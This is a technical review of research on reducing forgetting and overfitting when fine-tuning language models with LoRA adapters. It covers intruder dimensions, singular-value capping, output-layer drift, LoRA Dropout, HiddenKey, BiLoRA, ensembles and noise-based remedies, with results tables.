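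An adapter can add a new leading direction. Suppose a rank-1 adapter adds 5 to every entry of a matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), whose output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rows become (5, 8) and (6, 5), and the largest singular value becomes about 12.1. Its output direction is about (0.77, 0.63), which lies between the two old ones. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The new direction has a similarity of 0.77 to one old direction and 0.63 to the other. In two dimensions, at least one of these similarities must be 0.71 or more, but in 4,096 dimensions a new direction can have a similarity of only 0.016 to every old one.

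### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often creates large directions that the base model lacked, which they call intruder dimensions. They detect them in each weight matrix as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten output directions with the largest singular values after fine-tuning.
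3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the base matrix.
4. Count it as an intruder dimension if even its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

Intruder dimensions appeared in Biderman and colleagues' code and mathematics adapters for Llama-2-7B, and in two adapters that other developers had trained on Alpaca. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten largest directions.

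The number of intruder dimensions correlated with forgetting. The rank correlation was 0.97 across learning rates and epochs for RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in hidden words, and 0.59 for the Llama-2-7B models. Because longer training or a higher learning rate could increase both, Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to a fraction λ of its size, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the loss on text like that used in pretraining. The table gives relative changes, so −28.2% means that shrinking these dimensions removed 28.2% of the rise in loss caused by fine-tuning.

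| Training data | Rank | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −28.2% | −2.7% | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| | 64 | −14.2% | +0.3% | −29.1% | −5.8% |
| | 256 | −15.5% | +0.5% | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Code | 16 | −13.2% | −0.1% | −37.5% | −1.6% |
| | 64 | −4.3% | +0.3% | −12.7% | −5.0% |
| | 256 | −7.0% | −0.9% | −12.8% | −4.3% |

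Modestly shrinking an intruder dimension removed some forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring direction from the base model instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking just any large direction. But shrinking an intruder dimension also undoes part of the fine-tuning, and shrinking the whole adapter slightly might have worked as well.

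Intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting. More than half of the forgetting remained after the edit in every row of the table, although some matrices may have had further intruder dimensions that the edit left in place. Full fine-tuning on code also caused far more forgetting than LoRA, yet it created almost no intruder dimensions among the largest directions. Beyond the ten largest, the fully fine-tuned matrices contained about as many unfamiliar directions as the LoRA matrices did. Counting intruder dimensions also ignores their size, and *VeFA* (2025) reports that they can contain a large share of a layer's update even when the layer has only a moderate number of them.

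Small datasets do not seem to make the problem worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruder dimensions when they trained rank-8 RoBERTa adapters on smaller portions of one dataset. However, a smaller portion probably also meant fewer training steps, which could explain the result. The researchers did not measure forgetting in the Alpaca models.

### How strong an adapter must be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when an intruder dimension appears. It predicts one in a layer if

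(α/r)σ₁(BA) > θ,

where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter's product and θ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of the base matrix. They tested it by multiplying trained adapters by different strengths. The predicted strength was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of layers, and real adapters usually crossed the threshold slightly earlier than predicted.

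The formula also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning spread its update to a typical matrix over more than 300 directions, so none was strong enough to cross the threshold, whereas LoRA has to concentrate its update in at most r directions.

Some of the study's adapters were trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a small instruction dataset. The study measured forgetting by perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text. A rank-16 Alpaca adapter for Qwen2.5-7B gave a perplexity of 6.6 at half strength, 6.7 at normal strength and 6.8 at double strength. Its median layer would have developed an intruder dimension only at 3.8 times the normal strength. A rank-256 mathematics adapter for Llama-3.1-8B was closer to its threshold for intruder dimensions, and its perplexity rose from 7.2 at normal strength to 13.7 at double strength.

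To test whether location matters as well as size, Xie and Alanwar applied a mathematics adapter for Mistral-7B at double strength to only the 221 matrices predicted to be past their thresholds. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340. An update of equal total size in the remaining matrices raised it only to 39. The difference was much smaller for Qwen at four times normal strength, where the first update raised perplexity by 4.20 and the second by 2.69. These are strong interventions, but they use adapters at strengths that nobody would normally use.

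Xie and Alanwar retrained the fragile Mistral adapter with α capped in each layer to keep the layer below its threshold, and separately with half the learning rate. At normal strength, halving the learning rate worked as well as using the threshold formula to cap α.

| Mistral-7B, rank 256, mathematics data | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 62.6% | not given |
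| Ordinary LoRA | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| LoRA with capped α | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| LoRA at half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

Lowering α equally in every layer also worked about as well as setting a separate cap for each, so reducing the damage did not require knowing which layers caused it. Developers can still use the thresholds to identify a fragile model before any training.

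### Capping the adapter's singular values

In August 2026, Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, proposed limiting the size of the update throughout training. Their method, SCLoRA, writes the adapter as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds r trainable singular values:

1. Compute the singular values of the base matrix once and choose a quantile of them as a cap.
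2. Train U, Σ and V, with a penalty that keeps the columns of U perpendicular to each other, and likewise those of V.
3. During training, set any value in Σ that exceeds the cap back to the cap, and any negative value to zero.

Without the penalty in step 2, the numbers in Σ would not be the adapter's true singular values, and capping them would not reliably limit its size.

Wi and Park trained two Llama models on the combined training data of eight common-sense tasks. They measured retention by perplexity (lower is better) on PG19, a collection of books, and C4, a collection of web text.

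| Model | Version | Largest singular value of adapter | Task accuracy | PG19 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Base model | – | – | 6.66 | 7.58 |
| | LoRA | 13.16 | 74.7% | 8.69 | 10.54 |
| | SCLoRA | 5.09 | 79.4% | 7.79 | 9.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | Base model | – | – | 6.61 | 7.61 |
| | LoRA | 21.46 | 77.6% | 11.36 | 15.26 |
| | SCLoRA | 8.70 | 81.0% | 8.29 | 10.71 |

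SCLoRA learned more and forgot less on both models. It removed about 60% of the rise in C4 perplexity on Llama-2-7B and about a third on LLaMA-7B. Wi and Park conclude that growth in the adapter's singular values causes forgetting, but their method does more than cap those values.

The ablation on RoBERTa-base separates the effect of the cap from the effect of writing the adapter as UΣVᵀ. The base model filled in hidden words from a collection of books with 61.64% accuracy. After training on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, accuracy was 3.77% with ordinary LoRA, 17.57% with the UΣVᵀ form alone, and 32.00% with the cap added. After training on SST2, it was 32.35%, 49.65% and 51.29%, respectively. The cap added about 14 points on MRPC but less than two on SST2, where nearly all the benefit came from the UΣVᵀ form.

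### Which directions to train

Limiting an adapter's size leaves open which of the base model's directions it should change. An ordinary adapter starts with BA = 0, but several methods start it from a piece of the base matrix instead. They compute the SVD, select r neighbouring components, and set

B = UₛΣₛ^½, A = Σₛ^½Vₛᵀ, W_frozen = W₀ − BA.

Uₛ, Σₛ and Vₛ contain only the selected components. Fine-tuning still starts from exactly the base model, because W_frozen + BA = W₀, but it now updates those components directly.

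PiSSA (2024) selects the largest components because they should be the most useful for learning, while MiLoRA (2024) selects the smallest to leave the model's main knowledge alone. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) compared these choices with components from the middle. For their main analysis, they took an image classifier that had learned 1,000 categories and fine-tuned it on a second set of images, training 32 of the 768 components in each matrix at a time.

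Maximum accuracy on the new images was similar wherever the trained components lay. Forgetting was greatest when they lay at either end and least when they lay in the middle. Quercia and colleagues also ran experiments with language models on mathematics, programming and common-sense tasks, and report that neither PiSSA nor MiLoRA gave the best balance of learning and forgetting.

The poor retention of adapters that start from the smallest components is surprising, because those components mattered least when Quercia and colleagues deleted components of the base model one at a time. The explanation seems to be that B and A can rotate during training, so an adapter does not stay with the components it started from. Adapters that started at either end of the spectrum changed the model's largest component more than those that started in the middle. The study varied the starting components experimentally,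 but the link between these weight changes and forgetting is a correlation.

*OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) prevents this drift by removing from BA any part that overlaps with the k largest input or output directions of the base matrix, which keeps those directions and their singular values unchanged throughout training. Xiong and Xie report less forgetting on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with k set to 16 and 128. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) instead recommends training the leading directions first and using the others only later, arguing that random directions are more likely to interfere with what the model already does.

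Xie and Alanwar's experiments with artificial updates may explain why both recommendations can seem reasonable. Concentrated updates along the base model's leading directions never created intruder dimensions, while equally large updates in random directions created them in every matrix tested. Updating along the leading directions therefore avoids intruder dimensions but changes the directions the model depends on most. OPLoRA preserves those directions exactly by keeping the update away from them, but it does not limit the update's size, so a large enough update can still become an intruder dimension.

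### The output layer

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) attributes much of the forgetting to the output embedding, which LoRA usually doesn't adapt. This matrix, the last in a language model, has one row w_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its internal state h by w_t to get a score for token t, and converts all the scores to probabilities. Han, Song and Park argue that the rows for tokens missing from the new training data drift, causing the model to lose old knowledge.

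Whenever another token is correct, training lowers the score of the missing token t slightly, with a gradient of p_t·h, where p_t is its predicted probability. A missing token never appears as the correct answer, so no gradient pushes its score back up. These gradients are tiny, but the Adam algorithm divides each step by the recent size of the gradient:

step = −η·m/(√v + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, m is the average recent gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient consistently points the same way and √v is 5 × 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of η. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces the step to 0.05% of η. Han and colleagues propose this change for the output layer alone.

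They tested the explanation by freezing groups of weights during full fine-tuning on Korean text. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights elsewhere in the network reduced forgetting much less.

Han and colleagues measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A rise of one nat divides the typical probability of the correct token by e, about 2.72. The next table shows their rank-16 LoRA runs on 40 million tokens of Korean text, all at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

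| Model | Weights allowed to change | Forgetting (nats) | Improvement on Korean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Adapter only | 0.1210 | 0.2326 |
| | Adapter and output layer | 2.8204 | 0.1938 |
| | Adapter and output layer, with ε = 10⁻⁴ for the latter | 0.2517 | 0.2660 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Adapter only | 0.0623 | 0.3213 |
| | Adapter and output layer | 1.0179 | 0.3186 |
| | Adapter and output layer, with ε = 10⁻⁴ for the latter | 0.0773 | 0.3356 |
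| | Everything except the output layer, without an adapter | 5.1293 | −0.1371 |

Unfreezing Qwen's output layer made forgetting 23 times as large, increasing the rise in loss from 0.1210 to 2.8204 nats. The smaller rise lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 11%, while the larger one reduces it to about a seventeenth of its original value. Qwen's input and output embeddings share one matrix, so unfreezing the output layer also separated them. TinyLlama, whose matrices were already separate, still showed a 16-fold increase in forgetting.

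The last row shows that the frozen output layer only partly explains why adapters retain knowledge. Without the low-rank restriction, TinyLlama's forgetting was 5.1293 nats at the same learning rate, even with its output layer frozen. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, which suits full fine-tuning better, freezing the output layer reduced forgetting from 0.3550 to 0.1883 nats.

When Han and colleagues fully fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, freezing the output embedding removed 0.3% and 2.7% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models, and 11.6% in Qwen, where this also froze the input embedding. Freezing the feed-forward matrices removed 28% to 45%, but the models then learned 4% to 15% less. Raising ε for the output layer removed 6% to 15% of the forgetting on Alpaca and 30% to 43% on KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction dataset. Korean text omits most of the tokens that English text and code need, while English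 instruction data omits far fewer. The output layer's importance therefore depends on the vocabulary of the training data rather than on whether that data consists of instructions.

### Undoing changes after fine-tuning

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much smaller datasets in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They sorted short factual questions, most of them about locations, into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly. They then fine-tuned five Llama models on the questions for one epoch.

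Accuracy on unseen questions peaked after training on 240 examples. When LLaMA-3-8B was trained on facts that the base model never got right, its accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 facts than with 240. Training on the 1,920 unknown facts gave 45.5% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the same number of facts that the base model got right about half the time. As in Pletenev and colleagues' DBpedia runs, more examples also meant more training steps, so the decline can't be attributed to the number of facts alone.

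Ye and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's. With more training data, the difference first shrank and then grew sharply, especially for poorly known facts, as accuracy fell. To go beyond this correlation, they reset the most-changed weights to their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the changes without harming accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%.

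This held for the training questions as well as the unseen ones. If the discarded changes had mainly stored memorised answers, accuracy on the training questions should have fallen. The result suggests that much of the change was unnecessary even for fitting the training set. The questions were factual and in the same format as the training data, so the result doesn't show how much MMLU accuracy the same edit would recover.

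### Whether the explanations conflict

The accounts based on intruder dimensions and output embeddings mostly apply to different settings. Intruder dimensions arise in the attention and feed-forward matrices that adapters change. Ordinary LoRA leaves the output embedding frozen, so drift in that embedding cannot explain a benchmark drop after LoRA training on Alpaca or Dolly. Such drift explains why forgetting can become much worse when a developer also trains the output embedding on text with a very different vocabulary.

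The studies also differ on whether editing the weights after training helps. Shrinking intruder dimensions and restoring changed weights both recovered some of the loss, but reversing the shared drift of the output rows recovered less than 5% of it. Han and colleagues found that the remaining movement in those rows compensated for the drift, and removing that movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large in the three Korean runs. The results probably differ because the researchers edited different weights.

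Advice on which directions to train conflicts. This may be partly because the updates differ in size, since a direction that is safe for a small update may not be safe for a large one. Comparing the methods at the same learning rate cannot settle this, because B and A have much larger initial values when they start from large components than from small ones.

Smaller updates reduced forgetting in most of these experiments, whether the researchers shrank one direction, capped the singular values or halved the learning rate. The most direct evidence for small instruction datasets comes from the Alpaca adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed far below the strength at which its typical layer would develop an intruder dimension. The model's perplexity hardly changed even with the adapter at double strength, which is consistent with the tiny MMLU change in Lin and colleagues' Alpaca experiment.

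## Trials of dropout, noise and other remedies against memorising

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop an adapter from memorising its training set, most of which add randomness to training. They have usually tested these remedies on held-out examples of the training task, which can show whether a remedy narrows the generalisation gap but not whether it protects MMLU scores.

Most of the trials used GLUE and models with a few hundred million weights or fewer. GLUE's tasks range from about 2,500 to 393,000 training examples, and researchers train a separate adapter on each. Adapters can overfit the smaller tasks. In *BiLoRA* (Qiang, Zhang and Xie, 2024), ordinary LoRA was trained on CoLA, a set of about 8,500 sentences labelled as acceptable English or not, and the test loss eventually rose while the training loss kept falling.

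### How LoRA Dropout works

Lin and colleagues mask the adapter's weights and leave the base model whole. Each training step of LoRA Dropout goes as follows:

1. Draw N pairs of random masks. One mask in each pair has an entry for every input of the layer, and the other has an entry for every output. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. For each pair, set to zero the columns of A that belong to masked inputs and the rows of B that belong to masked outputs.
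3. Run the batch through all N masked versions of the model and average their losses.
4. Update A and B to reduce that average.

The training loss for an example x is therefore

L(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(x; θ₀ + Δθ(mᵢ)),

where θ₀ stands for the base weights, Δθ(mᵢ) for the adapter's weights under the i-th pair of masks, and ℓ for the ordinary loss. At test time the method draws N new pairs of masks and averages the N outputs. Lin and colleagues used p = 0.5 and N = 4.

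Suppose a rank-2 adapter is attached to a layer with four inputs and four outputs. A has the rows (1, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 1), and B has the rows (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 2). The table shows the product BA when the masks remove inputs 2 and 4 and outputs 1 and 4.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 (masked) | Input 3 | Input 4 (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (masked) | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
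| Output 2 | 4 | 5 → 0 | 3 | 7 → 0 |
| Output 3 | 7 | 5 → 0 | 4 | 6 → 0 |
| Output 4 (masked) | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 5 → 0 |

An entry of BA is kept only if both its input and its output are kept, which has probability (1 − p)². It becomes zero with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², or 75% at p = 0.5. In the example, 12 of the 16 entries become zero.

The masks could also have covered the rank dimension, which links the columns of B to the rows of A. Removing the second column of B and the second row of A would leave a product with the rows (1, 2, 1, 3), (2, 4, 2, 6), (1, 2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 1, 3). None of its entries is zero, but every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank has fallen from 2 to 1. The masked product in the table still has rank 2. Lin and colleagues did not mask the rank dimension because doing so makes the adapter less expressive without adding zeros to BA, and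 their theoretical argument for the method depends on zeros in that product.

### What LoRA Dropout achieved

Lin and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for the small model DeBERTaV3-base on eight GLUE tasks, with five seeds per task. LoRA Dropout raised the average score from 88.50 to 89.54.

| Task | Training examples | LoRA | LoRA Dropout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 85.20 | 88.09 | 2.89 |
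| MRPC | 3,700 | 89.95 | 91.42 | 1.47 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 91.60 | 92.00 | 0.40 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 69.82 | 71.32 | 1.50 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 94.95 | 95.87 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 93.87 | 94.56 | 0.69 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 91.99 | 92.22 | 0.23 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.65 | 90.85 | 0.20 |

The gain averages 1.6 points on the four smaller tasks and 0.5 on the four larger ones, as expected if the method reduces overfitting. However, the smaller tasks also have small test sets. RTE has 276 test examples, so its gain of 2.89 points is only eight more correct answers. If the method changed a tenth of the answers, that gain would be about one and a half standard errors, and averaging over seeds does not reduce this error.

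Better evidence comes from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with 10,570 validation questions in its first version. At rank 8, LoRA Dropout raised the share of exactly correct answers from 86.7% to 88.7%. The gain is about 211 questions, or more than six standard errors if a tenth of the answers changed. LoRA Dropout also improved results at ranks 2 and 4, and at all three ranks on the second version of SQuAD.

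These results don't support the idea that a high rank causes the overfitting. Ordinary LoRA did not get worse on SQuAD as the rank rose from 2 to 8. On the second version of SQuAD, the benefit of dropout shrank from 1.8 points at rank 2 to 1.1 at rank 8.

AdaLoRA, a different change to LoRA, brought nearly the same improvement on GLUE. It writes the adapter as UΣVᵀ and removes the least important directions during training. Lin and colleagues expected it to overfit more than LoRA because its importance scores come from gradients on the training set, yet it averaged 89.46 without their masks and 89.70 with them. The masks raised the average by a modest 0.24 points and slightly lowered scores on three of the eight tasks.

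LoRA Dropout also improved calibration. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 14.45 to 9.88 on RTE and from 11.00 to 8.56 on MRPC. Overfitted models tend to be overconfident, so this is further evidence that the masks reduce overfitting in the strict sense.

#### Which part of the method helps

Lin and colleagues compared four uses of dropout masks on MRPC and CoLA: in both training and testing, in training only, in testing only, and not at all. The full method, with masks in both, did best. Using masks only in testing made the model worse than ordinary LoRA. On MRPC, accuracy peaked at a medium dropout rate and rose with the number of masks.

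Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit of test-time masks to averaging, but scale may also matter. Ordinary dropout divides the surviving values by 1 − p to keep their average size constant, but Lin and colleagues' equations don't include this rescaling. At p = 0.5, each entry of BA survives a quarter of the time, so A and B are trained with BA at a quarter of its full strength on average. Switching the masks off for testing would then make the adapter's average update four times as large as in training. Adding masks only at test time would cut the average update of a normally trained adapter to a quarter. If the code follows the equations, the comparison mixes the effect of averaging with a change in the adapter's strength. Testing without masks but with BA divided by four would separate the two.

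The method takes a lot of computation because, with N = 4, each batch has to pass through the model four times in training, and so does each question at test time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable extra time but give no measurements. An ordinary adapter adds no computation at test time once a developer has merged it into W₀, but the freshly masked versions can't share one merged matrix.

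On general benchmarks, the evidence for LoRA Dropout is its single MMLU score after training on Alpaca, 1.86 points above ordinary LoRA's.

### Dropout in other places

The dropout option in standard LoRA software is simpler. During training only, it randomly zeroes elements of the input x before multiplying it by A, and rescales the rest. For one token, zeroing an element of x has the same effect as zeroing the corresponding column of A. But the software's version applies no dropout to B, draws a new mask for every token, and needs only one pass per batch.

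Dropout is a common setting, but there is little direct evidence of its effect. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems with 10% dropout, and the model still lost several points of general accuracy. They did not report a run without dropout, so dropout may have reduced the loss. Biderman and colleagues used 5% dropout in their LoRA runs and also reported no comparison without it.

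Masks can also act on the base model's internal signals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, compared several such methods and combined the best into HiddenKey. Its first mask acts on the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It sets the scores for some tokens to minus infinity, so that no token draws on them. Its second mask zeroes individual elements of the hidden representations in the feed-forward part of each layer.

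HiddenKey also runs each batch twice with different masks and adds a penalty for disagreement between the two output distributions, P₁ and P₂:

L_KL = ½[KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁)].

The penalty encourages predictions that don't depend on which signals are missing. This should make it safer to switch off the masks at test time, when HiddenKey needs only one pass.

On four GLUE tasks, HiddenKey raised RoBERTa-large's average score from 90.60 to 92.01. Hiding tokens from attention was enough to raise it to 91.69, and adding the second mask brought it to 91.78. The disagreement penalty added the remaining 0.23 points but made training about 50% longer, so a developer could get most of the gain from the first mask without the extra training time.

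HiddenKey also improved the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, the model used in the LoRA Dropout experiment on Alpaca. Accuracy rose from 88.45% to 90.25% on RTE, which is only about five more correct answers, and from 88.73% to 89.46% on MRPC.

The experiment that came closest to testing distribution mismatch used WebNLG, in which a model turns database facts into sentences. Some of its test examples come from categories absent from the training data. With GPT2-Medium, HiddenKey raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 62.30 to 62.49 on familiar categories and from 45.53 to 46.48 on new ones. The larger gain on new categories suggests that dropout can help a model apply a task to unfamiliar topics. However, the task itself stayed the same, and Wang, Chen and colleagues tested HiddenKey only on GLUE and two text-generation tasks, so their experiments don't show whether it preserves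 general knowledge.

### Training on two separate parts of the data

Qiang and colleagues reduce memorising by letting no part of the dataset train the whole adapter. BiLoRA writes the update as PΛQ, where P and Q contain directions and Λ contains the weight given to each pair of directions. It divides the training set 80 to 20 and alternates between two stages:

1. Train P and Q on the larger part while keeping Λ fixed.
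2. Train Λ on the smaller part, taking into account how P and Q respond to changes in Λ.

A direction that encodes only peculiarities of the larger part should help little on the smaller part, so the second stage should give it less weight.

On GLUE, BiLoRA raised RoBERTa-base's average from 87.2 to 87.9 over five seeds. Much of this gain depends on how Λ is expressed, so it cannot all be attributed to dividing the data. When Qiang and colleagues let Λ's values vary freely, the average was 87.4. It reached 87.9 only when they forced the values to be positive and add up to one.

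BiLoRA took 42% less time than LoRA over all eight tasks with RoBERTa-base, because it needed far fewer steps on the large datasets. It was slower on the four smallest, taking 240 minutes instead of 30 on MRPC. Overfitting is most likely on those four, which are also the closest in size to Dolly.

Qiang and colleagues also tested ordinary weight decay in AdaLoRA adapters. It lowered CoLA scores from 70.04 to between 67.87 and 68.42, and lowered QNLI scores too. On SST-2, the weakest setting raised the score by 0.16 points and the two stronger ones lowered it. This result is more relevant to LoRA than Biderman and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning, but neither suggests that weight decay is a dependable remedy.

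The GLUE comparisons share a weakness in that researchers report scores on the development sets, because the labels of the official test sets aren't public. Lin and colleagues took the general settings from earlier work on LoRA and AdaLoRA and tuned only those specific to their own method, but such extra tuning can raise a method's score even if the method itself contributes nothing.

### Averaging several adapters

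An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Several full copies of a large model would take up too much memory, but adapters are small. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) used LLaMA-13B, which takes up 25 gigabytes, with adapters of about 30 megabytes each. They trained five adapters on the same data, with different starting values and example orders, and averaged the five probabilities for each answer.

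On six multiple-choice tasks, with 20 epochs of training on each, ensembles of independently trained adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters. Keeping adapter dropout on at test time and averaging five passes through a single adapter brought only a marginal gain. Independent training evidently produces more useful variety than randomly masking one adapter's inputs.

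Two of the six tasks were the social science and STEM parts of MMLU. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained on 397 and 411 questions from these parts and tested on about 3,000 others from the same part. These scores therefore measure learning on a new task, not whether a model kept its general knowledge after training on something else.

The STEM ensemble shows how severe memorising can become, although accuracy alone would have hidden most of the overfitting. The ensemble answered 41% of the test questions correctly, much better than guessing, but its average loss was 4.04. That is almost three times the loss of a model that gave each of the four options a probability of 25% (ln 4, or about 1.39). The ensemble's expected calibration error was 0.40, so if nearly all of this was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%.

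Ensembling did not stop the loss from rising during training, but extreme weight decay did. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph applied this decay only to the adapter matrix B, with a strength λ of 100 to 1,000 instead of the usual 0.01. Each step multiplies B by 1 − γλ before adding the new update, where γ is the learning rate. With γ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, B shrinks by 5% per step when λ = 1,000, compared with 0.00005% at the usual strength. This stronger decay improved calibration but usually reduced accuracy somewhat. Decaying A as well made accuracy fall sharply, while decaying A alone left the loss high.

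In the general-knowledge experiment, five adapters were trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of 8,741 everyday reasoning questions, and tested as an ensemble on MMLU. The ensemble had better loss and calibration than a single adapter, but it did not fix the forgetting. This would be expected if all five adapters had damaged the same abilities, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between models.

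### Noise in the weights

Some methods add noise to the weights during training to find a flat region of the loss, where small changes in the weights hardly raise it, on the theory that such solutions generalise better to new examples. Flat-LoRA uses random noise. In 2025, Chang and colleagues introduced *LoRA-GGPO*, which instead chooses the perturbations according to the sizes of the gradients and weights. They report better results than LoRA on language understanding and generation tasks.

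Sliwa and colleagues independently tested Flat-LoRA, including on general benchmarks. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs, with three seeds, and measured general accuracy as the average of WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. At the best of seven noise levels, Flat-LoRA's general accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary LoRA. Its GSM8K accuracy was 25.3%, against LoRA's 24.8%.

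The standard deviations of general accuracy between seeds were 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the 0.7-point gain is only about one standard error. The other six noise levels changed general accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Picking the best of seven levels would produce a small apparent gain even if the noise had no effect.

Strong penalties on moving the adapter away from its starting point kept general accuracy at about 66%, roughly five points above ordinary LoRA. Flat-LoRA's gain, if real, closed only about a seventh of that gap.

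### Noise in the instructions

Noise can also go into the training text. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) altered instructions in six ways but left the responses unchanged. They deleted common function words, shuffled words, deleted random words, replaced words, inserted words, or added spelling mistakes. All but the first method affected about a quarter of an instruction's words. A model that has to give the right response to a garbled instruction is less able to rely on the exact wording of the training prompts.

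One study used LoRA to train the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on 122,806 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, all of Dolly and a third instruction dataset. It varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU, five-shot | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.8% | 56.3% | 64.5% |
| Trained on clean instructions | 65.8% | 58.4% | 63.0% |
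| 25% damaged | 65.9% | 58.5% | 66.0% |
| 50% damaged | 65.9% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| 75% damaged | 65.7% | 57.4% | 62.9% |
| 100% damaged | 66.0% | 58.4% | 66.2% |

The result in the second row may be more important than the remedy. MMLU accuracy did not fall after LoRA training on ordinary instruction data that included Dolly and a version of Alpaca. The test was five-shot, so better formatting is less likely to have hidden a loss of knowledge. Qwen's MMLU scores also stayed within about 0.2 points of its base score.

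The noise therefore had no MMLU loss to reverse. Its best result for Llama was 0.2 points above clean training, a difference of about 28 questions, which is well within sampling error. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scores rose and fell by about three points with no consistent relation to the amount of noise. When Alajrami and colleagues also damaged the instructions in the MMLU test, Llama scored 60.7% after clean training and 61.2% after training only on damaged instructions. Noisy training may make a model slightly more tolerant of badly written requests, which is a different benefit from retaining more knowledge.

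### Loss on the instruction

A developer can compute the loss on every token of a training example instead of only on the response, so the model also learns to predict the instruction. If the instruction has 80 tokens and the response 20, the instruction supplies 80% of the terms in the loss. The model learns from more varied text, and fitting a few short responses perfectly no longer brings the loss close to zero.

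In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), Shi and colleagues proposed computing the training loss on the instruction as well as the response. They report better results in many settings on tests that included MMLU, and attribute the improvement to less overfitting. The benefit was greatest for small datasets and for long instructions with short responses, so Dolly, which has fewer examples and longer prompts than Alpaca, should benefit more.

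### The evidence for each remedy

The table covers the remedies with detailed results. "Missing" means that the trials described above provide no evidence on general benchmarks.

| Remedy | Held-out data from the same task | General benchmarks | Seeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA Dropout | GLUE average 88.50 → 89.54 | MMLU 1.86 points above ordinary LoRA | Five on GLUE, one MMLU score per method | Four passes in training and at test time |
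| Ordinary adapter dropout | Marginal gain from averaging five passes at test time | Missing | Not applicable | Almost none, unless used for averaging |
| HiddenKey | Average on four GLUE tasks 90.60 → 92.01 | Missing | Repeated runs, with standard deviations | About 50% longer training |
| BiLoRA | GLUE average 87.2 → 87.9 | Missing | Five | Less time on large GLUE tasks, more on small ones |
| LoRA ensembles | Usually better accuracy and calibration on six tasks, two of them parts of MMLU | Forgetting on MMLU remained after training on CommonsenseQA, but calibration improved | Five adapters per ensemble | Five training runs, five passes at test time |
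| Flat-LoRA | GSM8K 24.8% → 25.3% | Average of three tests 60.9% → 61.6% at the best of seven noise levels | Three | Added noise during training, and a noise level to tune |
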